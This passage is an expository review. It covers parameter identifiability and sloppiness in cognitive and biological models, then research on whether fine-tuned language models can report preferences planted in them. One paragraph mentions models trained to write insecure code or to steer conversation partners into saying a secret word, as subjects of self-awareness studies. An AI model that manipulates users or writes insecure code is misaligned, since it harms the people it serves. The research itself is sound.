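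Changing the loss exponent can have much the same effect as changing λ. With a gain exponent g = 0.8, a loss exponent h = 1 and λ = 1, a gain of $20 is worth 11 and a loss of $20 is worth −20. The loss counts for nearly twice as much as the gain, although a λ of 1 is supposed to mean no loss aversion. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, make this point about the theory with unconstrained parameters. Setting both exponents to 0.8 and λ to 1.82 gives the same values for a gain and a loss of $20. For any loss between $10 and $40, the two settings differ by no more than about 15%, so telling them apart would take a lot of choices. According to Spektor and Kellen, Nilsson and colleagues found λ and the loss exponent extremely hard to recover, so they made the two exponents equal.

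Another reason to do so is that λ depends on the unit of money when the exponents differ (Walasek and Stewart, *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*). The person with g = 0.8, h = 1 and λ = 1 in dollars has a λ of 0.40 when the same amounts are in cents. The same choices then seem to come from someone who cares more about gains than losses.

Making the exponents equal doesn't make every parameter identifiable. Walasek and Stewart studied a common task in which people accept or reject a series of coin tosses, such as winning $20 on heads and losing $10 on tails. With both exponents set to 1, prospect theory becomes the weighted-choice model, with the gain and the loss as its two attributes. The weight of a 50% chance and the consistency of choice appear only as a product, so they can't be estimated separately, but λ can be identified because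 it is the ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight. The model also needs a bias term for people who tend to accept or reject gambles whatever the amounts.

λ was recovered poorly even in simulations with 100 gambles per person. When the true value was 2.25, the estimate fell below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. Walasek and Stewart explain this by plotting each gamble with its gain on one axis and its loss on the other. A straight line then separates the gambles a person accepts from those the person rejects. λ sets the slope of the line, and the bias helps to set its height. Few gambles change sides when the line pivots around its middle, so a change in the bias can largely offset a change in λ.

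Errors of this size can hide real relationships. A well-known brain-imaging study reported a correlation of 0.85 between people's λ on this task and a neural measure of loss aversion. Walasek and Stewart simulated studies of 15 to 35 people in which the true correlation was 0.65. When they used estimated values of λ, the median correlation was 0.10, and the correlations in individual simulated studies ranged from −0.73 to 0.77.

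Prospect theory's exponents also trade off against the consistency parameter. Take two lottery tickets with the same chance of winning, one paying $20 and the other $10. The prizes differ in value by 10 with an exponent of 1, and by 4.7 with an exponent of 0.8. A chooser with the lower exponent but about twice the consistency is as likely to pick the better ticket as a chooser with the higher exponent. If the tickets pay $40 and $20, the chooser with the higher exponent picks the better one 88% of the time and the other chooser does so 85% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take hundreds of choices.

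In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020) argue that such trade-offs are especially likely when a model combines a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. They found strong correlations between the two sets of parameters in prospect theory, in a model of how people sort objects into categories, and in a model of free recall. In their simulations, these correlations made it harder to detect how parameters differed between groups or related to outside variables. Changing how the model treats errors helped, for example by assuming that people make errors at a constant rate. Walasek and Stewart doubt that a constant error rate would solve the problem for λ in the coin-toss task, since the slope of the line would be just as hard to determine.

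### Comparing people on an arbitrary scale

When only a product of parameters is identifiable, researchers usually set one parameter to a constant and estimate the rest. The choice of constant doesn't affect how well the model fits, but it can change the conclusions about how people differ.

Suppose Ana and Ben are each choosing between flats. Ana's product of consistency and weight is 4 for floor area and 2 for quiet, while Ben's is 1 for floor area and 2 for quiet. The table shows how much each appears to care about quiet under three ways of fixing the scale.

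| What the researcher fixes | Ana's weight on quiet | Ben's weight on quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight on floor area at 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Largest weight at 100 | 50 | 100 |

Ben could care about quiet as much as Ana does, twice as much, or four times as much. All three possibilities predict the same choices, so none fits the data better than the others.

van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, show how this can mislead researchers who correlate parameters with something else about people. They simulated 20 participants trying to detect a signal in noise. An outside factor shifted each participant's criterion, which is how strong an impression had to be before the participant reported a signal. With the usual convention, which sets the spread of the noise to 1, the factor correlated strongly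 with the criterion, as it should. When they set the signal strength to 1 instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the noise. When they set the criterion to 1, all that was left was a weak negative correlation with signal strength and an even weaker one with noise.

The same thing happened when they reanalysed their own data on whether people who reproduce time intervals precisely make decisions differently. They used an evidence-threshold model like the earlier ones, in which the possible answers race each other. When they fixed the variability of the winning answer's evidence, precise timers had higher thresholds, as if they were more cautious. When they fixed the threshold, precise timers accumulated evidence for the wrong answer more slowly, as if they were better at ignoring irrelevant information. The two results are consistent, because a lower speed relative to the threshold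 is the same as a higher threshold relative to the speed. But a researcher who saw only one of them could easily report it as a discovery about caution or about attention.

The slot-machine model makes a similar assumption, that a payout of 1 is worth 1 to everybody. If a payout is worth γ to a particular player, all the player's values scale by γ, while the learning rate stays the same. The softmax rule then multiplies the values by β, so β and γ affect the choices only through their product. (van Maanen and Miletić write the combination as a ratio, but their learning rule leads to the product.) A patient group with a low β might choose more randomly than other people, or might care less about the payouts.

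### What the remedies cost

When only a product of parameters is identifiable, researchers have to fix one of them to set the scale. This is harmless as long as they remember that every other parameter is relative to the one they fixed. Van Maanen and Miletić recommend stating the units, much as people give a car's fuel efficiency in litres per kilometre. They also suggest fitting everyone together and fixing only the group's average for the scaling parameter, so that individuals can differ on it. This assumes that individuals lie fairly close to the average.

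Researchers can also reparameterise, which means reporting the combination of parameters that the data do determine. In the coin-toss task, Walasek and Stewart recovered the slope of the dividing line badly but the area under it almost perfectly. For evenly spread gambles, though, this area is just the share of gambles that a person accepts, so it doesn't allow the comparisons across gambles of different sizes that λ was meant to allow.

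Restricting the model removes a trade-off between parameters by removing one of them. Setting the bias to zero would make λ easier to estimate, but when Walasek and Stewart tried this on real participants, the fit became significantly worse for 15% to 48% of them. Assuming equal exponents for gains and losses has a similar drawback, because the researcher then can't discover that they differ.

A weaker restriction is a prior that favours some values without ruling out the rest. Spektor and Kellen tested a proposal to base the prior on parameter estimates from earlier participants. This did not consistently improve recovery, and a prior taken from the wrong population sometimes made recovery much worse. In one of their prospect-theory simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 57% to 66% of the time, even though the prior matched the population. The intervals looked normal,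 so a researcher with real data would have had no sign that they missed the true value so often.

Spektor and Kellen improved parameter recovery by changing the task. They started with a slot-machine experiment with two machines and 100 trials, and measured recovery by r², the squared correlation between true and estimated values.

| Design | r² for learning rate | r² for β |
|---|---|---|
| Two machines, 100 trials | 0.83 | 0.52 |
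| Two machines, 200 trials | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Four machines, 100 trials | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Two machines, 100 trials, unchosen payouts shown | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Using four machines helped almost as much as doubling the number of trials. But people may behave differently in the new task, because more options make it more demanding and people who can see what they missed may start paying attention to that. In the coin-toss task, researchers could tailor the gambles to each participant, but Walasek and Stewart advise against it when the aim is to compare people, because the choice of gambles affects the estimate of λ.

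Experimenters who plant preferences in a language model have more freedom here, because the model doesn't get tired or bored. They can ask it about thousands of pairs, make sure that no two attributes vary together, and include many close calls. But no selection of pairs will separate the weights from the consistency, because the two appear as a product in every trial. The model's report gives weights on an absolute scale, from −100 to +100, but the experimenters can't use it to separate the two, because the report is what they are testing.

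## What is a sloppy model, and can more data or a better experiment fix it?

A sloppy model's predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. Different parameter settings therefore often predict almost the same behaviour, and a researcher may need hundreds of thousands of trials to tell them apart. More data can improve parameter recovery in this case, but not when two settings predict exactly the same behaviour.

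### Stiff and sloppy directions

Researchers can use the Fisher information to work out which combinations the data will determine. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means finding the parameter values at which the log-likelihood peaks. If it drops steeply on both sides of the peak, only a narrow range of values fits well, and if it is almost flat, a wide range does. The Fisher information measures how sharp the peak is, averaged over all the data sets that the model could produce:

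I(θ) = −E[d² log L / dθ²]

With plenty of data, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√I, where I is the Fisher information. A model with several parameters has a Fisher information matrix, with a row and column for each parameter. The diagonal cells measure how sharp the likelihood's peak is along each parameter when the others are held fixed, and the other cells measure how far a change in one parameter can offset a change in another.

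*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Fisher information matrix through linear models, where the arithmetic is exact. Suppose someone rates flats instead of choosing between them, and each rating is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Floor area is x₁ and ceiling height is x₂, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In this city, larger flats nearly always have higher ceilings, so their correlation is 0.999. After n ratings, the matrix has n in both diagonal cells and 0.999n in the other two.

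Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives 1.999n times the same vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 0.001n times that vector. Because the matrix only rescales these two vectors, they are its eigenvectors, and the factors 1.999n and 0.001n are its eigenvalues. The first eigenvector corresponds to the sum of the two weights and the second to their difference. Standard errors are proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.999/0.001), or about 45, times that of the sum.

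With 100 ratings, the standard error is 0.10 for the sum of the weights and 4.5 for their difference. If the true weights are 2 and 1, the researcher will learn that they add up to about 3, but not which is larger. Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 changes a typical rating by only 0.045, far less than the noise. The sum is called a stiff direction, and the difference a sloppy one.

More ratings would help, but slowly. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, so reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.10 takes about 200,000 ratings. A better experiment needs far fewer ratings. If the researcher invents flats in which floor area and ceiling height are unrelated, both eigenvalues equal n, and 100 ratings give a standard error of 0.14 for both the sum and the difference.

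When people choose between flats instead of rating them, each trial's contribution to the matrix has an extra factor of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing flat A. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.02 when p is 0.98, so one close decision contributes about as much as a dozen easy ones with the same attribute differences.

### Seventeen models of cells

The flat example has only two eigenvalues, while real sloppy models have many, spread over many orders of magnitude. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) takes the term from earlier work by Kevin Brown and James Sethna on biological models with many poorly known parameters. Brown, Sethna and others had used 68 data points to fit a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors. The fit left every parameter very uncertain, with the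 top of each 95% interval more than 50 times the bottom. Yet the model made precise predictions about what would happen if an experimenter interfered with the cell, and experiments confirmed some of them.

To find out whether this was unusual, Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and the body clock. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the corresponding standard errors differed by more than a factor of a thousand. The eigenvalues were spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no natural cutoff between important and unimportant combinations. Most eigenvectors also mixed many parameters, so a modeller can't simply delete unimportant parameters.

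They then worked out how precisely researchers could estimate the parameters from very good data. They assumed that there were 100 times as many data points as parameters, that each data point had an error of 10%, and that the model was exactly right. In most of the models, many parameters still had a 95% interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

Psychologists have found something similar in a model of how people read aloud. In *Understanding the complexity of computational models through optimization and sloppy parameter analyses*, Perry, Evertz and colleagues fitted versions of the model to seven databases and found that many of its parameters had very little effect on its performance. They present this as good news because it means the model is simpler to understand than its number of parameters suggests.

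### Why sloppy doesn't mean unidentifiable

Sloppiness depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Identifiability depends on whether the smallest one is zero. A third property, practical identifiability, depends on whether the smallest eigenvalue is large enough for the researcher's purpose. The flat example can produce every combination:

| Ratings | Correlation between attributes | Largest eigenvalue ÷ smallest | Standard error of the difference |
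|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 1,999 | 4.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | Infinite | No estimate possible |

Collecting more ratings multiplies both eigenvalues by the same factor, so the model is as sloppy after 200,000 ratings as after 100, although by then the researcher knows both weights well. With only four ratings of uncorrelated attributes, the model isn't sloppy, but the estimates of the weights are poor.

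Many papers have confused these properties. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, responded to the idea that nobody can estimate the parameters of a sloppy model. They took six models, including the growth-factor model, that count as sloppy by a common rule of thumb, a smallest eigenvalue less than about a thousandth of the largest. All six were identifiable in the sense that perfect data would distinguish each parameter setting at least from nearby ones. Chis and colleagues conclude that researchers should check identifiability directly instead of inferring it from sloppiness. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, agree that the two properties are distinct, and point out that science has examples of all four combinations of sloppy or not and identifiable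 or not.

Sloppiness also depends on the units of the parameters. If the researcher describes the flats with the sum and difference of the weights, and measures the difference in units 45 times as large, both eigenvalues are about n. The model is no longer sloppy, although the researcher has learned nothing new about the weights. Gutenkunst and colleagues measured changes in the logarithms of the parameters, which removes the effect of units but is still a choice. In *The Geometry of Sloppiness*, Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2018) make this choice explicit by defining sloppiness as a comparison between two measures of distance. One measures how easily noisy data can distinguish two parameter settings, and the other is a chosen reference distance between the parameter values themselves.

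Recent work concentrates on practical identifiability, which bears more directly on whether an estimate is usable. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) recommends first proving that perfect data would determine the parameters, then checking separately how well limited, noisy data can do so. It also warns against assuming that a textbook example's result holds for a study that measures something else. Preston and colleagues recommend simulating data from known parameter values and then trying to infer those values from the data alone, which is parameter recovery. In *A Data-Assimilation-Augmented Optimization Framework for Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2026), a parameter passes this check if the average relative error of its estimates is no larger than the measurement error. With 5% noise in the data, the estimates must be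 within 5% of the truth on average.

A Fisher calculation needs no simulated participants, so it is useful for comparing many possible experiments before running any. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes an automated research system in which a language model proposes hypotheses and a separate procedure uses the Fisher matrix to check whether existing data can answer a question and to rank new experiments. But the matrix describes the likelihood only near one setting of the parameters, so it can miss a second, distant peak. It can also be wrong close to the peak. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, show that the usual calculation leaves out part of the curvature, and that this omission matters most in sloppy directions. In their HIV infection example, it made the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty wrong by more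 than a factor of ten. A recovery study is slower but doesn't rely on this approximation.

### One hundred choices between slot machines

Spektor and Kellen show how serious the problem can be in psychology. They started from an experiment by Samuel Gershman in which people chose between two slot machines 100 times, in four blocks of 25, and saw only the payout of the machine they had chosen. They considered four models:

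- Model 1 has one learning rate and the consistency parameter β.
- Model 2 has separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected.
- Model 3 adds to Model 1 a "stickiness" parameter, which makes people more or less likely to repeat their last choice.
- Model 4 has both additions, for a total of four parameters.

Gershman had also proposed basing the prior on estimates from previous participants. To test this, Spektor and Kellen fitted the models to data from 166 people and simulated 1,000 players per model from the distribution of the resulting estimates. They then fitted the simulated choices with and without the prior. This is the best possible case for the method, because the prior matches the population exactly. The table shows how well each parameter was recovered, measured by r², for the simplest and the most complex model.

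| Parameter | Maximum likelihood | With matching prior |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: learning rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model 1: β | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Model 4: learning rate, better than expected | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Model 4: learning rate, worse than expected | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Model 4: β | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Model 4: stickiness | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Across all four models, the prior raised r² for seven of the twelve parameters and lowered it for five. When Spektor and Kellen instead drew the players' true values evenly from the whole permitted range, the prior no longer matched them and lowered r² for eleven of the twelve.

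Part of the trouble is that Gershman's method gives each parameter its own prior. In a sloppy model, several parameters can change together without much effect on the choices, and separate priors do little to rule out such joint changes. In the flat example, a prior that makes extreme weights unlikely still doesn't favour 2 and 1 over 1 and 2. The prior also comes from the same kind of unreliable estimates it is meant to improve. Spektor and Kellen found that the learning rates estimated from real people clustered near 0 and 1, with few in between, and that some estimates of β were 50, the maximum they had allowed.

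They therefore tried a prior for prospect theory that included the correlations between parameters. In one condition, a matching prior raised r² for loss aversion to about 0.75, compared with 0.52 for a flat prior. But r² for the consistency parameter stayed below 0.1, and the 95% intervals became less trustworthy. As mentioned earlier, these intervals contained the true value only 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% for the flat prior. So a good prior can help rank people on one parameter while making the researcher overconfident about all the parameters.

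Spektor and Kellen blame the experiment, which provides too little information. More trials, more machines and showing the unchosen machine's payouts all raised r² in Model 1, but each player's estimate was still very uncertain. In the original design, the average 95% interval for β covered 67% of the permitted range, about 33 points out of 50. Doubling the trials or showing the unchosen payouts reduced this to 58%. Intervals for the learning rate were narrower, and either change reduced them from 42% of the range to 30%.

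They also tried 2,000 trials. Twenty times as many trials would normally make an interval about 4.5 times narrower, but the average interval for β only halved, to 33% of the range. The Fisher information suggests why. Once a player has learned the payout rates, each choice provides this much information about β:

D² × p(1 − p)

Here D is the difference between the machines' values and p is the probability of choosing the better one. The payout rates in each block of the simulated two-machine task differed by 0.2. For a player with a β of 5, p is 0.73, and the standard error is about 1.1 after 100 choices. For a player with a β of 40, p is 0.9997, and the standard error is about 27 after 100 choices and still 6 after 2,000. Players with a high β make so few mistakes that nearly every extra trial adds almost no information about β.

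A harder task would reveal more about these players. If the payout rates differed by 0.05 instead of 0.2, each choice would provide about 20 times as much information about a β of 40, equivalent to increasing the number of trials from 100 to 2,000. But each choice would provide only about one-thirteenth as much information about a β of 5. These figures assume that players know the payout rates exactly, though close rates take longer to learn. A researcher who doesn't know people's β in advance would do best to mix easy and hard pairs.

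### When a better experiment breaks the model

Choosing experiments to determine every parameter can go wrong if the model leaves something out. Apgar and colleagues searched more than 160,000 possible experiments on the growth-factor model and found five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. White and colleagues tested this proposal using a more realistic model in place of a real cell. This model had 70 parameters and described some of the chemical reactions in more detail. They simulated the five experiments on it and fitted the simpler model to the results.

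The simpler model had fitted the original experiments well, but it could not fit these. With 7,000 data points, a good model should have a total squared error of about 7,000, in units of the noise, but the fits never got below 96,000. The parameter estimates became much more precise. Some had been uncertain by a factor of up to a million, and the uncertainties were now about 40%. But the model's errors were now so large that almost any outcome was compatible with it, so it had lost its predictive power.

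The same thing happened with real data. White and colleagues had a model of DNA repair that explained why, in mice given two doses of radiation, cell survival depended on whether the larger dose came first. The model fitted the 19 original experiments reasonably well. After they added experiments chosen to determine its parameters, bringing the total to 35, it fitted badly and no longer reproduced the effect of dose order.

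White and colleagues explain this by saying that a sloppy model can leave out many details because the data barely depend on them. An experiment that makes the data depend on every parameter in the model may also make them depend on details the model omits. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, and the misfit is useful because it reveals that something is missing. But cognitive models leave out a lot, and small omissions can matter. Spektor and Kellen found that recovery dropped dramatically when they simulated players who initially valued each machine at 0.5 but fitted a model that set those initial values to 0. A psychologist who redesigns a task to estimate β should therefore check that the model still fits people's choices in the new task.

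### Predictions without parameters

Some modellers think searching for exact parameter values is a mistake. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, write that in biology "parameter values themselves are generally of little interest". The growth-factor model is good evidence for this view, since it predicted well even though all its parameters were uncertain. Fitting the whole model to data determines the stiff combinations, which the predictions mostly depend on.

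In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities*, Gutenkunst and colleagues also considered measuring each parameter directly. One of the model's predictions depended on 24 parameters. To match the fit's precision on that prediction, experimenters would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%. If they measured 23 precisely and knew the other only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction could become useless, even though every parameter would be better known than after the original fit. This is because the errors in direct measurements don't fall along the sloppy directions.

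This argument works best for predictions about cases that resemble the data. In the flat example, 100 ratings are enough to predict the person's average rating of another flat in the same city with a typical error of 0.14. But if a flat is one standard deviation above average in floor area and one below in ceiling height, its predicted rating depends on the difference between the weights, and the standard error is 4.5. Preston and colleagues warn that parameters that don't matter for the original data can become critical when a researcher uses the model in a new setting. Gutenkunst and colleagues accept that some predictions will be poor, and want modellers to calculate each prediction's uncertainty from all the sets of parameter values that fit the data, not just the best-fitting set.

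Whether sloppiness matters therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. Neuroscientists often use slot-machine models to calculate how much reward a person expects on each trial and look for brain activity that follows the same pattern. Spektor and Kellen point out that sloppiness barely affects this use, because settings that predict nearly the same choices also imply nearly the same expectations, apart from their scale.

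It matters much more to a psychologist who wants to say that patients choose inconsistently because their β is low. Predicting the patients' choices well is weak evidence for that claim about β if a different β and learning rate would predict them almost as well. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) makes the same point about biology, where sloppiness can weaken the link between a good fit and the underlying mechanism. It recommends systematically comparing such models with simpler ones. The psychologist could also restrict the claim to a combination of parameters that the data do determine, though that combination may have no clear psychological meaning.

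Researchers who grade a language model's account of its own preferences need the parameters too, because the model reports a separate weight for each attribute. Suppose a language model has rated 100 flats from the city with the 0.999 correlation. A regression on its ratings gives weights of 4 and −1, but the model reports 2 and 1. The signs for ceiling height differ, but the ratings provide almost no evidence against the report, because each estimated weight has a standard error of 2.2 and both pairs of weights add up to 3.

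Atkinson and colleagues avoided most of this problem by drawing the attribute values at random. With 16 decisions per character, some chance correlations remain, and these might make the largest eigenvalue about ten times the smallest. In most of the biological models, it is more than a million times the smallest. The estimated weights can still be noisy, but more decisions would reduce the noise in every direction.

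## Can language models report preferences that were planted in them?

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report planted preferences moderately well. After Plunkett and colleagues planted the preferences, the weights that the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. The researchers then trained the models on examples of correct reports, and the correlation rose to about 0.75 for characters that the examples didn't cover.

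### Predicting an answer and naming a tendency

Earlier experiments gave models easier tasks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own output. For example, a model might be given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning on 30,000 such questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts not used in training.

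Binder and colleagues then tested whether another model could predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself. They trained GPT-4o on the same number of facts about the behaviour of Llama 70B, a model from Meta. Although GPT-4o is the more capable of the two, it predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own 48.5% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that a model has access to facts about itself that its training data don't contain. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) points out that differences in the two models' training data, or in what they learn easily, could produce the advantage without any introspection. Llama might learn its own habits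 from examples faster than GPT-4o does just because it already has them.

Predicting an answer also doesn't require knowing the reasons for it. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally, arrive at "Fuji", and read off the second letter. This would fit the cases where self-prediction failed. For example, the models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, and a whole story is probably too long to work out internally.

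One of their experiments came closer to planting preferences. They fine-tuned a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict its own behaviour, using 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This extra training contained no questions about the model's own behaviour, but it also changed the model's answers to other prompts. On prompts where the answer had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

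Betley and colleagues (2025) planted broad tendencies in models and asked the models to name them. For instance, they fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices without describing the choices as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which one of these models describes its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking".

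In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tests on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained one model to take risks, one to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation partner into saying a secret word. Even when they trained only a rank-one adapter on a single layer, the risk-taking model described itself correctly every time, and the coding model did so in 85% of its answers. The models with a secret word revealed it in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

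A tendency like risk-seeking has only one opposite, so a model could easily guess correctly. Testing for it is like running a recovery study that checks only whether the fitting routine gets the sign of one parameter right. Plunkett and colleagues also planted preferences through examples, but they asked the models for numbers.

### Experiment 1: five hundred random weights

Plunkett and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet make up 100 kinds of decision, each with its own decision-maker, with some editing by hand. Besides Macbeth, who chooses between flats, the decision-makers include Thor, who buys a refrigerator, and Jason Bourne, who buys a central vacuum system. The vacuum system's five attributes are suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. All 500 target weights were random, so Bourne was as likely to want a loud vacuum with a short hose as a quiet one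 with a long hose.

The experiment then had three stages.

To plant the preferences, the researchers fine-tuned both models on 5,000 example choices, 50 for each character. An example for Bourne might compare a vacuum system with 597 air watts of suction and a 45-foot hose to one with 926 air watts and a 31-foot hose. The models were trained to answer with a single letter, A or B.

The fine-tuned models then made 50 new choices for each character, with each choice in a separate conversation. These choices supplied the data for the learned weights.

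Plunkett and colleagues showed the model more pairs of options and changed only the instruction, which now told the model to report its weights without revealing its decision. They wanted the model to be in the middle of a choice when it answered, because they thought this might make the weights easier to report. They discarded invalid answers, such as those that left out an attribute.

The table shows the correlations across the 500 attributes. Its last row comes from Experiment 2.

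| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned and reported weights, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The planting worked well. The weights behind the models' choices closely matched the target weights. The models' reports were less accurate but clearly better than guesses, even though neither model had been trained to describe its preferences. The 95% intervals for agreement between learned and reported weights were 0.47 to 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.42 to 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini.

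The model played characters such as Macbeth and Bourne mainly for convenience. The characters kept the 100 preferences apart and avoided a clash with earlier training that had taught the models to deny having preferences. A report about how the model chooses when it plays a character might seem different from a report about itself, but the researchers found similar results when they later ran similar experiments in which the model chose for itself.

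### What the controls exclude

Drawing the weights at random prevents a model from scoring well by common sense. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, shows what can happen without this precaution. Agarwal trained a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In one test, Agarwal told the model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which common ones it would not use. The original model, which had no such training, still named at least one of the five in 65% of its replies, since anyone might guess these ingredients. A researcher who tested only a trained model and got 65% could have mistaken that for self-knowledge.

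Even with random target weights, some of the model's old assumptions about what people like may survive fine-tuning. A model that reported ordinary human tastes would then agree slightly with its own learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues measured this effect by asking the models the same questions before fine-tuning, when they could rely only on common sense. Those reports correlated with the weights they later learned at 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini. The interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.02 to 0.19, so common sense may have helped it slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the correlation of 0.54 after fine-tuning. The comparison also accounts for anything a model had read before the experiment about how much people care about ceiling height.

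Separate conversations also prevent the model from inferring the weights from its earlier choices. A model that can see 50 of its own choices could do this, as the logistic regression does, and it could do it equally well for somebody else's choices.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are generally sceptical of claims that models introspect, but they call this "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They accept that the model couldn't have worked out the answer from its prompt. They add that anyone who can sample the model's choices can also estimate the weights, since the experimenters measured them that way. The model therefore has an advantage only over an observer who sees a single conversation. An observer who ran the regression on all 50 choices would do better than the model, because that regression defines the correct answer.

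### Experiment 2: training on correct reports

Plunkett and colleagues next tested whether practice helps. They took the models with planted preferences and fine-tuned them again, this time to answer the question about weights with the correct numbers. The training covered 50 of the characters, with one example each, and the test used the other 50. They then repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped and averaged the results.

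Agreement between learned and reported weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the average improvement was 0.16 to 0.29. Memorised answers can't explain the improvement, because the weights were drawn independently. Knowing that Macbeth dislikes floor space, for example, doesn't help a model predict which refrigerators Thor prefers. In a third experiment, the training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted.

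The models may have improved because they learned how to answer the question, not because they came to know more about their preferences. The original prompt specifies a scale from −100 to +100 but doesn't explain what a negative weight means. A model that knew Macbeth wanted a small flat might have reported a large positive weight for floor area, meaning that size mattered a lot to him. Fifty examples would be enough to correct such a misunderstanding. Either kind of improvement would help a user who wants accurate reports.

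The researchers used the target weights as the correct answers, although the learned weights describe the model's choices more accurately. They worried that training on the learned weights could teach the model a shortcut. Suppose planting tends to produce weights that are closer to what most people want than the targets are, so that a target of −60 for floor area becomes −40 and a target of +20 for natural light becomes +35. A model trained to report −40 and +35 could learn to shift every answer towards what most people want. This rule would improve its score on new characters too, but only because it describes how planting usually fails. Training on −60 and +20 gives the model no reason to learn it.

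The choice rewards the model for saying −60 when −40 is closer to the truth. It also limits the score a model can get by reciting the target weights, because even a perfect recitation would agree with its learned weights only as well as the targets do, at 0.84 or 0.87.

### When planting makes reports worse

A model can't always report a behaviour that was trained into it. Agarwal trained the recipe model first by ordinary fine-tuning on recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients with substitutes, and separately by reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own recipes and earned a higher reward for using fewer banned ingredients. Both methods raised the share of dishes for which it avoided all five ingredients from 4% to about 90%.

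The model's reports got worse after training. Agarwal asked it to list the ingredients it would use in a dish, then any that a traditional chef would add but it would avoid. It named an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients before training, 0.16 after fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. Mixing 20 examples of correct self-description into the fine-tuning data didn't restore the reports.

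This is weaker evidence against self-report than it looks, because the model had to answer with words that the training discouraged. Training also made it much less likely to name these ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use. It correctly included at least one of them for 93% of dishes before training, 36% after fine-tuning and 14% after reinforcement learning. The model did better when Agarwal asked what it would personally put in a dish. Its replies correctly indicated whether it would leave out a given ingredient 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Plunkett and colleagues avoided the problem of discouraged words because they trained their models to answer A or B, which gave the models no reason to avoid the names of attributes.

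Agarwal's model is also small, with 8 billion network weights, and size may matter. In 2026, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the first planted-preference experiment on open models. When they trained every layer, they got accurate reports of the planted preferences only from models with about 30 billion network weights.

### How people compare

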